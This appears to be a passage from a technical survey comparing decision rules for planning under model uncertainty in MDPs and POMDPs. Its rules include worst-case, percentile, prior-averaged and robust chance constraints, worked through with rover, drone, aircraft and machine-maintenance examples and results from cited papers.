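They also allow for errors in the estimated reward distribution by requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimate. If the estimate is Gaussian or has a similar shape, this is equivalent to using the estimate with a stricter confidence level. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) tests a related approach on a machine replacement problem where the rewards in the riskiest state are the most uncertain.

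### Percentiles with a hidden state

All these methods assume that the agent sees its state, but the owner of a real machine may have only indirect signs of wear, such as vibration. Kim (2016) studies maintenance in this situation in *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems*. His planner protects against errors in the nominal model by planning for the worst case rather than a percentile.

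The percentile criterion also applies to POMDPs, since it needs only a policy's expected reward under each model. The prostate cancer study gave its four monitoring programmes equal weights, so a policy's 75th percentile is the cost it stays within under at least three of them. This is 2.54 for the multi-model policy and 2.65 for the policy planned for Johns Hopkins. Of the five policies compared, the multi-model policy is best by the percentile criterion, whereas the Johns Hopkins policy is best by the worst-case rule.

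Finding the best policy is harder than comparing a few. Li and Denton could add the model's identity to the hidden state because they were maximising an average, and an ordinary POMDP also maximises an average over hidden states. When the objective is a percentile, adding the model's identity does not produce an ordinary POMDP, because a percentile is not an average.

Checking a policy that has already been chosen is much easier. The designer can fix the policy and a reward level, then draw 59 models from the posterior and calculate the policy's expected reward under each. If the policy reaches that level under all 59, the designer can be 95% confident that it does so under at least 95% of the posterior, because a policy that fell short under more than 5% of the posterior would pass less than 5% of the time. The check takes 59 policy evaluations and no further planning, and it also works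 for a limit on failure probability.

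## One rover problem solved under five decision rules

The problem of the rover on soft ground has only three policies worth comparing, so we can use it to show where the rules for handling a wrong model disagree. The probability p of soft soil is now uncertain, with a weight of 0.8 on p = 0.05 and 0.2 on p = 0.3. The average of p is still 0.1, and the instrument is still right 90% of the time.

Driving direct is worth 10(1 − p) and fails with probability p. A rover that inspects gets a correct "firm" reading with probability 0.9(1 − p) and earns 10. It gets a "soft" reading with probability 0.1 + 0.8p and earns 6 on the detour. Subtracting 1 for the inspection makes this policy worth 8.6 − 4.2p, and it fails with probability 0.1p. Taking the detour without inspecting is worth 6 and never fails.

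With a failure bound of Δ = 0.02 and deterministic policies, the five rules give these answers:

| Rule | Choice | Nominal reward (p = 0.1) | Failure if p = 0.05 | Failure if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest nominal reward | Drive direct | 9 | 5% | 30% |
| Chance constraint on the averaged model | Inspect | 8.18 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Highest worst-case reward | Inspect | 8.18 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Failure bound met in 90% of models, by weight | Detour | 6 | 0% | 0% |
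| Robust chance constraint | Detour | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The chance-constrained planner uses only the averaged model, under which inspecting has a failure probability of 1% and meets the bound.

The worst-case planner also inspects, but it compares only rewards, without applying the failure bound. At p = 0.3, inspecting earns 7.34, driving direct earns 7 and the detour earns 6.

The last two rules give the same result here only because the bad model has 20% of the weight, and the 90% rule allows at most 10% to be excluded. If the bound had to hold for only 80% of the weight, the rover could inspect. It could also inspect under the robust chance constraint if Δ were 0.03. Tightening Δ from 0.03 to 0.02 therefore lowers nominal performance by 2.18 points, or 27%.

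Randomising recovers much of this loss. A rover that inspects with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the detour fails exactly 2% of the time if p = 0.3, and its nominal reward is 7.45. Randomising would not help the worst-case planner here, because all the policies that risk soft ground do worst under the same model. It can help a great deal when different policies have different worst models. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and uncertain rewards in which either action alone guarantees nothing, and choosing each half the time is best.

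The term "robust chance constraint" can also refer to a constraint on reward rather than on physical failure. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* applies a chance constraint to the total reward and requires it to hold for every reward distribution in a set.

### A thousand rovers in the same region

For a single rover, the average failure probability of 1% is correct if the prior weights are correct. It is misleading for an agency that sends 1,000 inspecting rovers to separate sites in one region. The agency expects to lose 10 rovers, but p is the same across the region, so it will lose about 5 if p = 0.05 and about 30 if p = 0.3. Treating the averaged model as true would put the chance of losing more than 20 rovers below 0.2%, but the chance is about 19% when both possible models are kept separate.

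The agency can do better by learning which model is right. Suppose the first 50 rovers inspect the ground and then take the detour whatever the reading, earning 5 each at no risk. On average, they will get 7 "soft" readings if p = 0.05 and 17 if p = 0.3. If they get 12 or more, the other 950 rovers take the detour. Otherwise, those 950 inspect the ground and act on their own readings. This plan identifies the right model at least 95% of the time, whichever model is right.

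Its overall failure rate is below 0.5% under both models, so it satisfies the robust chance constraint. Its average reward over the two models is about 7.7 per rover, compared with 6 if every rover takes the detour. The robust bound therefore reduces reward much less when the agency can gather evidence about the model before taking risks.

### An instrument of unknown accuracy

Now let p be 0.1 and let the instrument's error rate e lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3. Inspecting is worth 8.6 − 4.2e, because swapping p and e leaves its reward unchanged, and it fails with probability 0.1e. The table compares this case with the previous one, and with a third in which p and e can both be as high as 0.3:

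| What is uncertain | Worst-case reward: direct | Worst-case reward: inspect | Worst-case reward: detour | Worst-case planner's choice | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 7 | 7.34 | 6 | Inspect | 3% |
| Instrument | 9 | 7.34 | 6 | Drive direct | 10% |
| Both | 7 | 6.42 | 6 | Drive direct | 30% |

When only the instrument is uncertain, the worst-case planner drives direct because the reward for doing so does not depend on the instrument. The failure probability is then five times the bound. Caution is most warranted when both are uncertain, yet the planner then selects the policy with the highest failure probability. As in the heaven-and-hell maze, an unreliable reading no longer justifies the reward given up to obtain it. A robust chance constraint with Δ = 0.02 would require the detour in all three cases.

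Worst-case planning therefore limits failure only if the designer constrains or penalizes it. With only the instrument uncertain and a penalty of L for each failure, the worst-case rewards are 9 − 0.1L for driving direct, 7.34 − 0.03L for inspecting and 6 for the detour. Inspecting is best when L is between about 24 and 45. Under the nominal model it was best when L was between 9.1 and 218, so a rover with a penalty of 100 would switch from inspecting to taking the detour.

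*Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) studies a similar rover, which samples rocks on Mars with a sensor of uncertain accuracy. The paper checks whether a safety requirement holds rather than choosing among decision rules. Its method looks for a barrier certificate, a function of the belief that satisfies a set of inequalities as the belief changes. If one exists, the requirement holds for every sensor accuracy in the given range.

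### Failure bounds for aircraft and spacecraft

No published test appears to compare a chance-constrained POMDP policy with a worst-case one on the same problem. The closest evidence comes from planners that express safety as a probabilistic constraint and require that constraint to hold throughout an uncertainty set.

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, impose what amounts to a robust chance constraint. The policy must reach its target with at least a stated probability under every model in the set, and the planner can minimise expected cost at the same time. One of their problems is aircraft collision avoidance, with 175,861 states. The nominal probability of a correct observation is 95%, which is also the upper end of both intervals they tested. The table gives the solving time for each requirement, with a limit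 of one hour:

| Required probability of no collision | Accuracy 95% | Accuracy 90% to 95% | Accuracy 75% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 93% | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 95% | 274 s | 1,476 s | No policy found |
| 97% | 340 s | No policy found | No policy found |

The planner could meet a 3% failure bound under the nominal model, but not when the accuracy might be as low as 90%. A policy that meets the bound in that case may still exist, because the solver can get stuck at a local solution and its policies respond only to the latest observation. A policy with memory might do better.

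Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, give policies memory and measure the effect of ignoring model uncertainty. Their spacecraft can switch between 36 orbits to avoid other objects, but a switch may fail and the spacecraft may misjudge where the objects are. The probabilities of a successful switch and a correct location can each be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Policies planned for the nominal model had a probability of a close encounter up to 60 percentage points higher than robust policies did, but robust planning took roughly ten times as long. The 50% to 95% interval is very wide, and a smaller model error would raise the probability of a close encounter by less.

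They also planned for an intruding aircraft that accelerates in a given direction with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, then tested the policy with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. In the worst case, the policy succeeded only 55% of the time. The paper gives a success rate of 99.7% for policies planned for the wider range and 76% for those planned for the narrower one. These figures are probably swapped, since widening the range cannot raise the best achievable worst-case success rate. If so, planning for the wider range raises the guaranteed success rate over that range from 55% to 76%.

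In the spacecraft and intruder tests, the planner maximises the probability of avoiding an encounter or a collision. Worst-case planning limits failure in these tests because avoiding failure is the objective, unlike in the rover problem.

### How much a nominal policy can lose

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that ignoring model uncertainty can be about as harmful as choosing a policy at random. Their theorem needs an uncertainty set of only two models. If π° is the best policy for the nominal model and π* is the robust policy, there are problems in which

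worst-case value of π° ≤ worst-case value of π* − c/(1 − γ)

where c is a positive constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the loss grows as fast as the largest possible value does.

For example, a rover might have to choose one of two sites to work at permanently. At site A it earns a reward of 1 a day under the nominal model, but nothing under the other model, in which the ground there is impassable. At site B it earns 0.9 a day under both. With γ = 0.99, the nominal planner chooses site A, which has a value of 100 under the nominal model but 0 under the other. The robust planner chooses site B, which has a value of 90 under both.

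The theorem is about agents that see their state, but it also covers POMDPs, because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. It establishes only that such problems exist. In the soil example, driving direct has a worst-case reward of 7, less than 5% below the robust policy's 7.34. When only the instrument is uncertain, the nominal and robust policies are the same.

### Worst-case rewards with worst-case limits

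A planner can protect both reward and safety by solving

maximise over π the minimum over M of reward, subject to the maximum over M of expected cost ≤ B

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) evaluates the constraint under the worst model for that constraint, which may differ from the worst model for reward. If the cost counts only the first failure and B = Δ, the constraint is a robust chance constraint, and the rover again takes the detour.

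Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show that replacing the constraint with a weighted penalty in the objective, as the Mars landing planner did, can miss the best policy in such problems even if the agent may randomise at every step. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state but must also spend enough time in another. When it tries to move, it stays put with a probability between 25% and 75%.

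The paper's numbers for this example do not work, because they require a constraint value of 1 and no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a reward of 1.73 for the best policy and an upper limit of 1.75 from pricing. The gap is small in this example, and choosing between two policies at random at the start would close it.

Their own algorithm doesn't use a penalty weight. If the current policy violates a limit in the worst case, the algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce the violation. Otherwise it adjusts the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. In a grid world where the agent may slip, it learned a longer, safer path, while a method that ignored model uncertainty took the shortest one.

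Ma and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. A robust method that ignored the limit got the highest reward but exceeded it. Their method stayed within the limit and got more reward than a robust method that penalizes energy use.

Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, measures how much a larger uncertainty set raises costs. A factory owner minimises the working cost of a machine while keeping a second cost, from lost production and inferior goods, below a limit. Both costs are evaluated under the worst model in the set. A parameter σ controls how far most transition probabilities can move from their estimates. At σ = 0.07, a transition with an estimated probability of zero can have a true probability of up to 7%.

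| σ | Guaranteed working cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.95 |
| 0.01 | 92.71 |
| 0.03 | 107.93 |
| 0.05 | 122.52 |
| 0.07 | 137.53 |
| 0.3 | No policy meets the limit |

The guaranteed cost rises by 62% between σ = 0 and σ = 0.07. A larger set also makes the planner evaluate every policy under worse models, so this increase does not measure the loss in nominal performance. The first row already includes some uncertainty about a machine that has just had a minor repair.

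Much of the increase comes from letting many probabilities be wrong at once. When Varagapriya also limited the combined size of the errors in each state to 0.01, there was a policy with a guaranteed cost of 90.44 even at σ = 0.3. But the extra limit made the problem harder to solve, and even with only seven states, the solver often could not confirm the best policy within four hours.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, consider worst-case methods too conservative and too hard to compute. They instead group models by distance from the nominal one and learn how much weight to give each group. Their method allows for errors that do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. They report better safety and control in simulated robot tasks. But according to their main theorem, the method is equivalent to the worst-case problem when the weights still allow for the worst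 models. In that case, it can make the computation easier but not the solution less conservative.

### Certifying a failure bound from data

A robust chance constraint becomes less restrictive as data rule out the worst models. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, from September 2026, turns this into a learning method for problems where the state is visible and failure means exceeding a cost budget. For each state and action, the planner samples some transitions and keeps every distribution that is reasonably consistent with them. It then works backwards to find an upper limit q on a policy's failure probability:

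q(s, b, h) = maximum over the remaining distributions p of Σₛ′ p(s′) q(s′, b′, h + 1)

Here b is the budget left at step h, and b′ is the budget left after the next cost. The planner accepts only policies whose limit does not exceed the permitted risk. With high probability, the set contains the true model and the limit is valid for every policy at once, so the planner can search for a good policy without collecting new data to check each candidate.

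Inspecting meets a 2% bound if p is at most 0.2. If a survey finds soft ground at 4 of 80 sites, the paper's formula rules out a p above 0.2 with 95% confidence, so the rover may inspect. An exact binomial test would allow this after one soft site in 22. The paper's formula needs more data because it relies on a more general and looser inequality.

The paper tests the method on a simulated power network with a battery. The probability of too much overload on the lines must be at most 15%. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the planner found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. With fewer samples, it chose a more cautious policy with a return of 4.452, so uncertainty about the model lowered the return by 0.3%.

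A method that limited expected cost strictly enough to guarantee the same 15% failure bound found no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with the true model, its return was 4.455. Its cost limit excludes some policies that satisfy the failure bound, no matter how much data is available.

The guarantee assumes that the planner can sample any action in any state, including dangerous ones. That is possible in a simulator, but a rover would have to drive onto soft ground to collect some of the data. The method also relies on a solver for the constrained planning problem, and that solver may be slow.

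## Which kinds of model uncertainty each rule can represent

When both the soil and the instrument were uncertain in the rover problem, the worst case combined the worst soil with the worst instrument. That is reasonable if dust hides soft ground and also clouds the sensor, but too pessimistic if the sensor fails mainly on firm ground. A planner can use such a connection between soil and sensor only if its rule lets the designer express it.

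Four rules for limiting failure differ in the kinds of model uncertainty they can represent: a standard chance constraint on one model, a chance constraint averaged over a prior, a percentile rule, and a worst-case rule (the robust chance constraint).

### Priors, lists and ranges

The averaged constraint and the percentile rule both need a prior, so a designer who has only an uncertainty set would have to make up the weights. The worst-case rule does not use weights, so in the rover problem it gives the same answer whether the bad soil has a weight of 20% or 0.001%.

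A standard chance constraint cannot represent a prior over the model's parameters or a set of possible values for them. The designer can first average the parameters to get a single model, but this gives the correct average failure probability only in simple cases. It worked for the rover because the failure probability was proportional to the uncertain parameter.

Every rule except the standard one can represent a finite list of candidate models. With a prior over the list, the model's index becomes part of the hidden state, as in the prostate cancer study. An interval contains infinitely many models, so the same method would need a continuous hidden variable, which a planner would have to approximate.

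Under the worst-case rule, intervals and other convex sets are often easier to handle than lists of models. Most methods for robust POMDPs assume a convex, rectangular set and a model that can change at every step. Bovy and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable or too cautious for a list of rival models. They also proved that a designer can rewrite any such list so that its models differ only in their transitions and rewards, or only in their sensors and rewards. So in principle, a method that handles disagreement about how a bird population changes can also handle disagreement about how well surveys measure it.

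The rival models must measure reward on the same scale, because an expert who uses larger reward values can bias the policy. A robust chance constraint avoids this problem if the experts agree on what counts as failure, since probabilities always range from 0 to 1.

### Linked parameters

Suppose a drone flies a route with two legs, and the wind stays the same for the whole trip. A north wind makes the first leg dangerous, and a south wind makes the second dangerous.

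| Assumption | Failure probability, first leg | Failure probability, second leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North wind | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| South wind | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rectangular set, worst case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

A rectangular set lets the probabilities for each leg vary independently, so it includes a model in which both legs are dangerous and the total failure probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With a failure bound of 0.15, the trip satisfies a robust chance constraint over the two winds but violates the same constraint over the rectangular set. The difference grows with the length of the route. With ten legs and ten possible winds, each making a different leg dangerous, the true risk would still be 0.1, but the worst-case risk over the rectangular set would be 0.65.

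The averaged constraint and the percentile rule also accept the two-leg trip, whatever the weights, because the risk is 0.1 under both winds. A standard constraint can express the link only if the designer adds the wind to the hidden state, which makes it a constraint with a prior. If the designer averages the hazards instead, each leg has a risk of 0.05 and the total is 0.0975. This is slightly too low because the averaged model allows both legs to be dangerous on the same trip and counts that as a single failure.

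Grand-Clément distinguishes rectangular sets in which every state-action pair varies independently from less strict ones in which only the states do. The less strict sets can express a link between two actions in the same state, such as two buttons of which exactly one works, but not a link between different states, such as the wind's effect on two different legs.

Designers accept these limits because sets without them are hard to compute with. Grand-Clément gives a proof that finding even a fixed policy's worst case over a general convex set can be NP-hard.

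He also describes a compromise in which the probabilities may depart from the nominal model at most k times in a run. If the drone's nominal model is calm weather and each departure makes one leg dangerous, the worst-case risk is 0.1 for k = 1 and 0.19 for k = 2. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state and can then solve the problem step by step. However, this assumes the agent knows how many departures have occurred, and Grand-Clément questions how it could know this from the states alone.

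Some links between the transition probabilities of different states do not change the worst case. For example, the transition probabilities in every state may be known mixtures of a few unknown distributions. If the reward for each step does not depend on the next state, a policy that considers only the current state then has the same worst-case reward under this uncertainty set as under its rectangular version.

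### Fixed and changing unknowns

If the wind can turn between the legs, 0.19 is the correct worst case, since the drone could meet a north wind on the first leg and a south wind on the second. Grand-Clément proved more generally that, for agents that see their state, links between states do not affect the worst case if an imaginary opponent can choose new probabilities at every step after seeing the current state. A designer who uses a rectangular set for linked parameters is therefore planning as if the model could change during the run.

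An agent can learn a fixed unknown because each outcome is evidence about the next one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one that always leads to a reward of 1 and one that always leads to 0, without knowing which is which. It can pick at random the first time and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and two steps per round, this guarantees an expected reward of 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knows the right action from the start.

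If the rewarding action can change in every round, past outcomes are no help. The agent can do no better than choose at random each time, which guarantees 2.37.

The guarantee also falls to 2.37 if the unknown is fixed but the designer adds models to the set to make it convex. The set then includes a model in which each action leads to the reward half the time, which leaves nothing useful to learn under that model. This is one reason methods for convex sets can be too cautious when the uncertainty is between rival models.

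The plan for 1,000 rovers relied on the frequency of soft soil being the same across the region. If the frequency could vary freely from site to site, the first 50 readings would provide no evidence about the other 950 sites, and inspecting could again carry a 3% risk.

Between these extremes, an unknown may change according to a known probability law. Suppose the wind is equally likely to start in the north or the south and has a 10% chance of reversing between the legs. The designer can add the wind to the hidden state and use an ordinary POMDP, which gives a risk of 0.0995.

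If the wind is drawn independently for each leg, with equal probabilities, the risk is 0.0975. The averaged model gives the same risk, so a standard chance constraint is correct here. More generally, when the model is redrawn independently at every step and the agent never sees the draw, the risk depends only on the average probabilities.

A percentile rule can still represent the separate draws. The four possible wind sequences have risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.19 and 0, so the trip meets a bound of 0.15 in 75% of them.

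### When step-by-step planning works

Dynamic programming, which the Mars landing planner used, relies on storing a single value for each state. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) determined which rules for handling model uncertainty work with this method. They considered the case where the agent sees its state, the set of possible models is convex, and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others.

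| Rule applied across models | Model fixed for the run | Model redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Valid | Valid |
| Best case | Valid | Valid |
| Average | Not valid | Valid |
| Percentile | Not valid | Not valid |
| CVaR | Not valid | Not valid |

It has been proved that no other rule works among those that depend only on the distribution of a policy's expected rewards across models and never rank a policy above one with a higher expected reward under every model.

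Dynamic programming fails for the average in their example. A process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and stays the same at every step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average value is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. If dynamic programming were valid, putting this value into the one-step calculation would return the same number, but it returns 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.347.

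The calculation fails because it uses the average of X at every step. A process that has already continued once probably has a high X, so the chance of continuing twice is 1/3 instead of 1/4. If X is redrawn at every step, the chance is 1/4 and the calculation is correct. The worst case also causes no difficulty, because the least favourable X is 0 at every step.

Independence between states matters because an agent can hedge when their parameters are linked. In a case adapted from one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that starts in state A earns 1 − p on average, where p can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In state B, it can accept a gamble worth 2p − 1 or refuse and earn 0. An agent that is certain to start in B should refuse, because the gamble could be worth −1. If A and B are equally likely, always refusing guarantees only 0, because p could be 1. Accepting half the time guarantees 0.25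 for every p, because the gamble does well exactly when A does badly. The best action in B therefore depends on whether the agent might have started in A, which a single value for B cannot represent.

Benyamine and colleagues note that a larger state may make dynamic programming work for some of the excluded rules. Adding the model number to the hidden state does this for the average, because the stored value then depends on what the agent has learned about the model. Their finding that dynamic programming fails for the excluded rules without a larger state also applies to POMDPs, since these include problems where the agent sees its state. They do not show that it works for the remaining rules when states are hidden.

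### What the opponent sees and when it commits

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* treats a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and an opponent called nature, in which each player may see only part of the state. The game's value depends on when nature's choices become fixed and on whether nature sees the agent's current action before choosing.

The paper uses a delivery drone to illustrate when nature chooses. A dented blade causes an unknown drift that stays the same for the whole flight, so nature must commit at the start. Wind can change, so nature may choose again at every step. In an intermediate case, a city tries out different positions for monitors in its no-fly zones, so the probability of detection can vary at first but becomes fixed once the city settles on the positions.

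This timing can matter when the state is hidden, as with the rover that measured sand grains. An agent that sees its state and faces a fully rectangular set needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice later. When the state is hidden, the agent bases its actions on past observations, and nature can exploit this if it knows those observations too. In the paper's example, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if nature commits at the start, but only 65½ if nature can keep changing its choice.

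The order of moves matters much more in another example, where the agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses first but only 30 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing. These figures fit a choice between an action worth 300p and one worth 300(1 − p), with p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses p without seeing the action, the agent can pick each action with equal probability and expect 150 whatever p is. If nature sees the action first, it can set p to 0.1 or 0.9 to make that action worth 30.

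The same thing can happen with a failure bound. Suppose the drone must keep its failure probability at or below 0.15 and can take either of two routes. The wind gives one route a failure probability of 0.2 and leaves the other safe. If the wind does not depend on the drone's choice, the drone can meet the bound by flipping a coin, which gives a risk of 0.1. If an opponent can see the choice and then set the wind, the risk is 0.2 and the drone fails to meet the bound.

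Published methods differ in these assumptions, and the papers often leave them unstated. According to the paper, Osogami's method lets nature choose at every step after seeing the action, while the methods of Suilen et al. and Cubuktepe et al. make nature commit at the start. Saghafian defines his problem with one fixed but unknown model, yet his algorithm lets the model change at every step.

Rules based on a prior cannot represent an opponent that reacts to the agent, because a prior fixes the probabilities in advance. The worst-case rule can, but a reactive opponent is too pessimistic a model of a dented blade, which does not react. The resulting policy is still safe, because any risk limit that holds against a reactive opponent also holds against a weaker one.

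Nature's own problem gets harder as it observes less. Grand-Clément points out that if nature must choose before observing the current state, it faces a problem much like a POMDP and has to act on a belief about the agent's state.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* treats robust POMDPs as games and uses results from game theory to prove two things for a fixed number of steps. An optimal policy always exists, and the value does not depend on which of the two players commits to a full strategy first. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

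Latha and colleagues proved in October 2026 that robust POMDPs are equivalent to games for fully rectangular uncertainty sets with a finite number of corners, including sets defined by intervals. Nature can choose again at every step, based on its own observations and the agent's current action. Every pair of strategies in the robust POMDP has a counterpart in the game that gives the same distribution of total reward, apart from a constant scale factor.

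The equivalence also covers the probability of failure if failure is the only event that affects the total, because the whole distribution stays the same. The theorem applies to one total at a time, so it does not directly cover maximising reward under a separate failure bound. It also does not cover the linked winds, because they do not form a rectangular set.

### Sets of priors

A designer may have some idea how likely each model is without being able to defend exact weights. A distributionally robust rule uses a set of priors and requires the guarantee to hold for all of them. For a finite list of models, with Pₘ as the failure probability under model m, the chance constraint becomes

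Σₘ λₘ Pₘ(failure) ≤ Δ for every prior λ in the set

This constraint is the same as the averaged constraint when the set contains only one prior, and the same as the robust chance constraint when the set contains every possible prior, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the worst model.

In the rover problem, inspecting fails 0.5% of the time on good soil and 3% on bad soil. If the bad soil has weight w, the average failure rate is 0.5% + 2.5% × w, which is within a 2% bound when w is at most 0.6. A designer who is sure only that w is between 0.1 and 0.5 can let the rover inspect, whereas the robust chance constraint would require the detour.

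The same idea works for expected reward in a POMDP. The solver that Bovy and colleagues used for the bird problem lets an opponent choose any prior over the models. For a narrower range of priors, the designer can treat each extreme prior as a separate model with its own initial belief, because a policy's expected reward is linear in the prior and its worst case is therefore at one of the extremes.

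When the model is redrawn at every step, a set of priors adds little to the worst-case rule. Grand-Clément explains that if agents see their state and the draws for different states are independent, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust problem over the average models. Suppose the probability of a north wind can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 on each leg. In the worst case, each leg has an average risk of 0.07 and the total risk is 0.135, which is within the bound of 0.15.

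Nakao, Jiang and Shen developed a distributionally robust method for POMDPs in 2021. According to *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, the method assumes that the agent can see nature's earlier choices. The drone would meet this condition only if it learned after each leg what the probabilities had been, which its own success or failure does not reveal.

### Models outside the set

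Suppose an east wind makes both legs dangerous, but the designer has considered only north and south winds. When the wind is from the east, the true risk is 0.19, yet all four rules accept the trip under a risk bound of 0.15. Experience does not correct the mistake, because the east-wind model starts with a weight of zero and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero.

A set that contains the true model with 95% probability, such as a credible region used for percentiles, gives a 95% guarantee. But the 95% depends on assumptions about the data, for example that the process generating them has not changed since.

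If the true model is outside the set, but its probability for any event at each step is within ε of the probability under some model in the set, the two models' failure probabilities over N steps differ by at most Nε. For the drone, an error of 0.02 per leg adds at most 0.04 to the risk. Over 100 steps, an error of 0.0001 per step can raise a 1% risk to 2%.

A designer can also reserve some weight for the possibility that every listed model is wrong. If the designer sets that weight at 1% and assumes the plan would fail in that case, a 5% bound requires the average risk under the listed models to be at most about 4%. No plan could meet a bound below 1%, however safe it is under the listed models.

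The table summarises what each rule can express:

| Kind of uncertainty | Standard chance constraint | Chance constraint with a prior | Percentile rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights on the models | Only as one averaged model | Yes | Yes | No, it ignores the weights |
| A set without weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Finite list of models | No | Yes, with weights | Yes, with weights | Yes |
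| Intervals and other convex sets | No | Only with a prior over the range | Only with a prior over the range | Yes |
| Linked parameters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the set is not rectangular |
| Unknown but fixed for the run | No | Yes, and the agent can learn | Yes, and the agent can learn | Yes, but learning helps only with some sets |
| Redrawn at each step from a known distribution | Yes, as the averaged model | Yes | Yes, over sequences of draws | Only as a range |
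| Free to change at each step | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chosen by an opponent that sees the history | No | No | No | Yes |
| Set of priors | No | Yes, if the bound must hold for each prior | Yes, if the guarantee must hold for each prior | Yes, with each extreme prior as a model |
| True model left out | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
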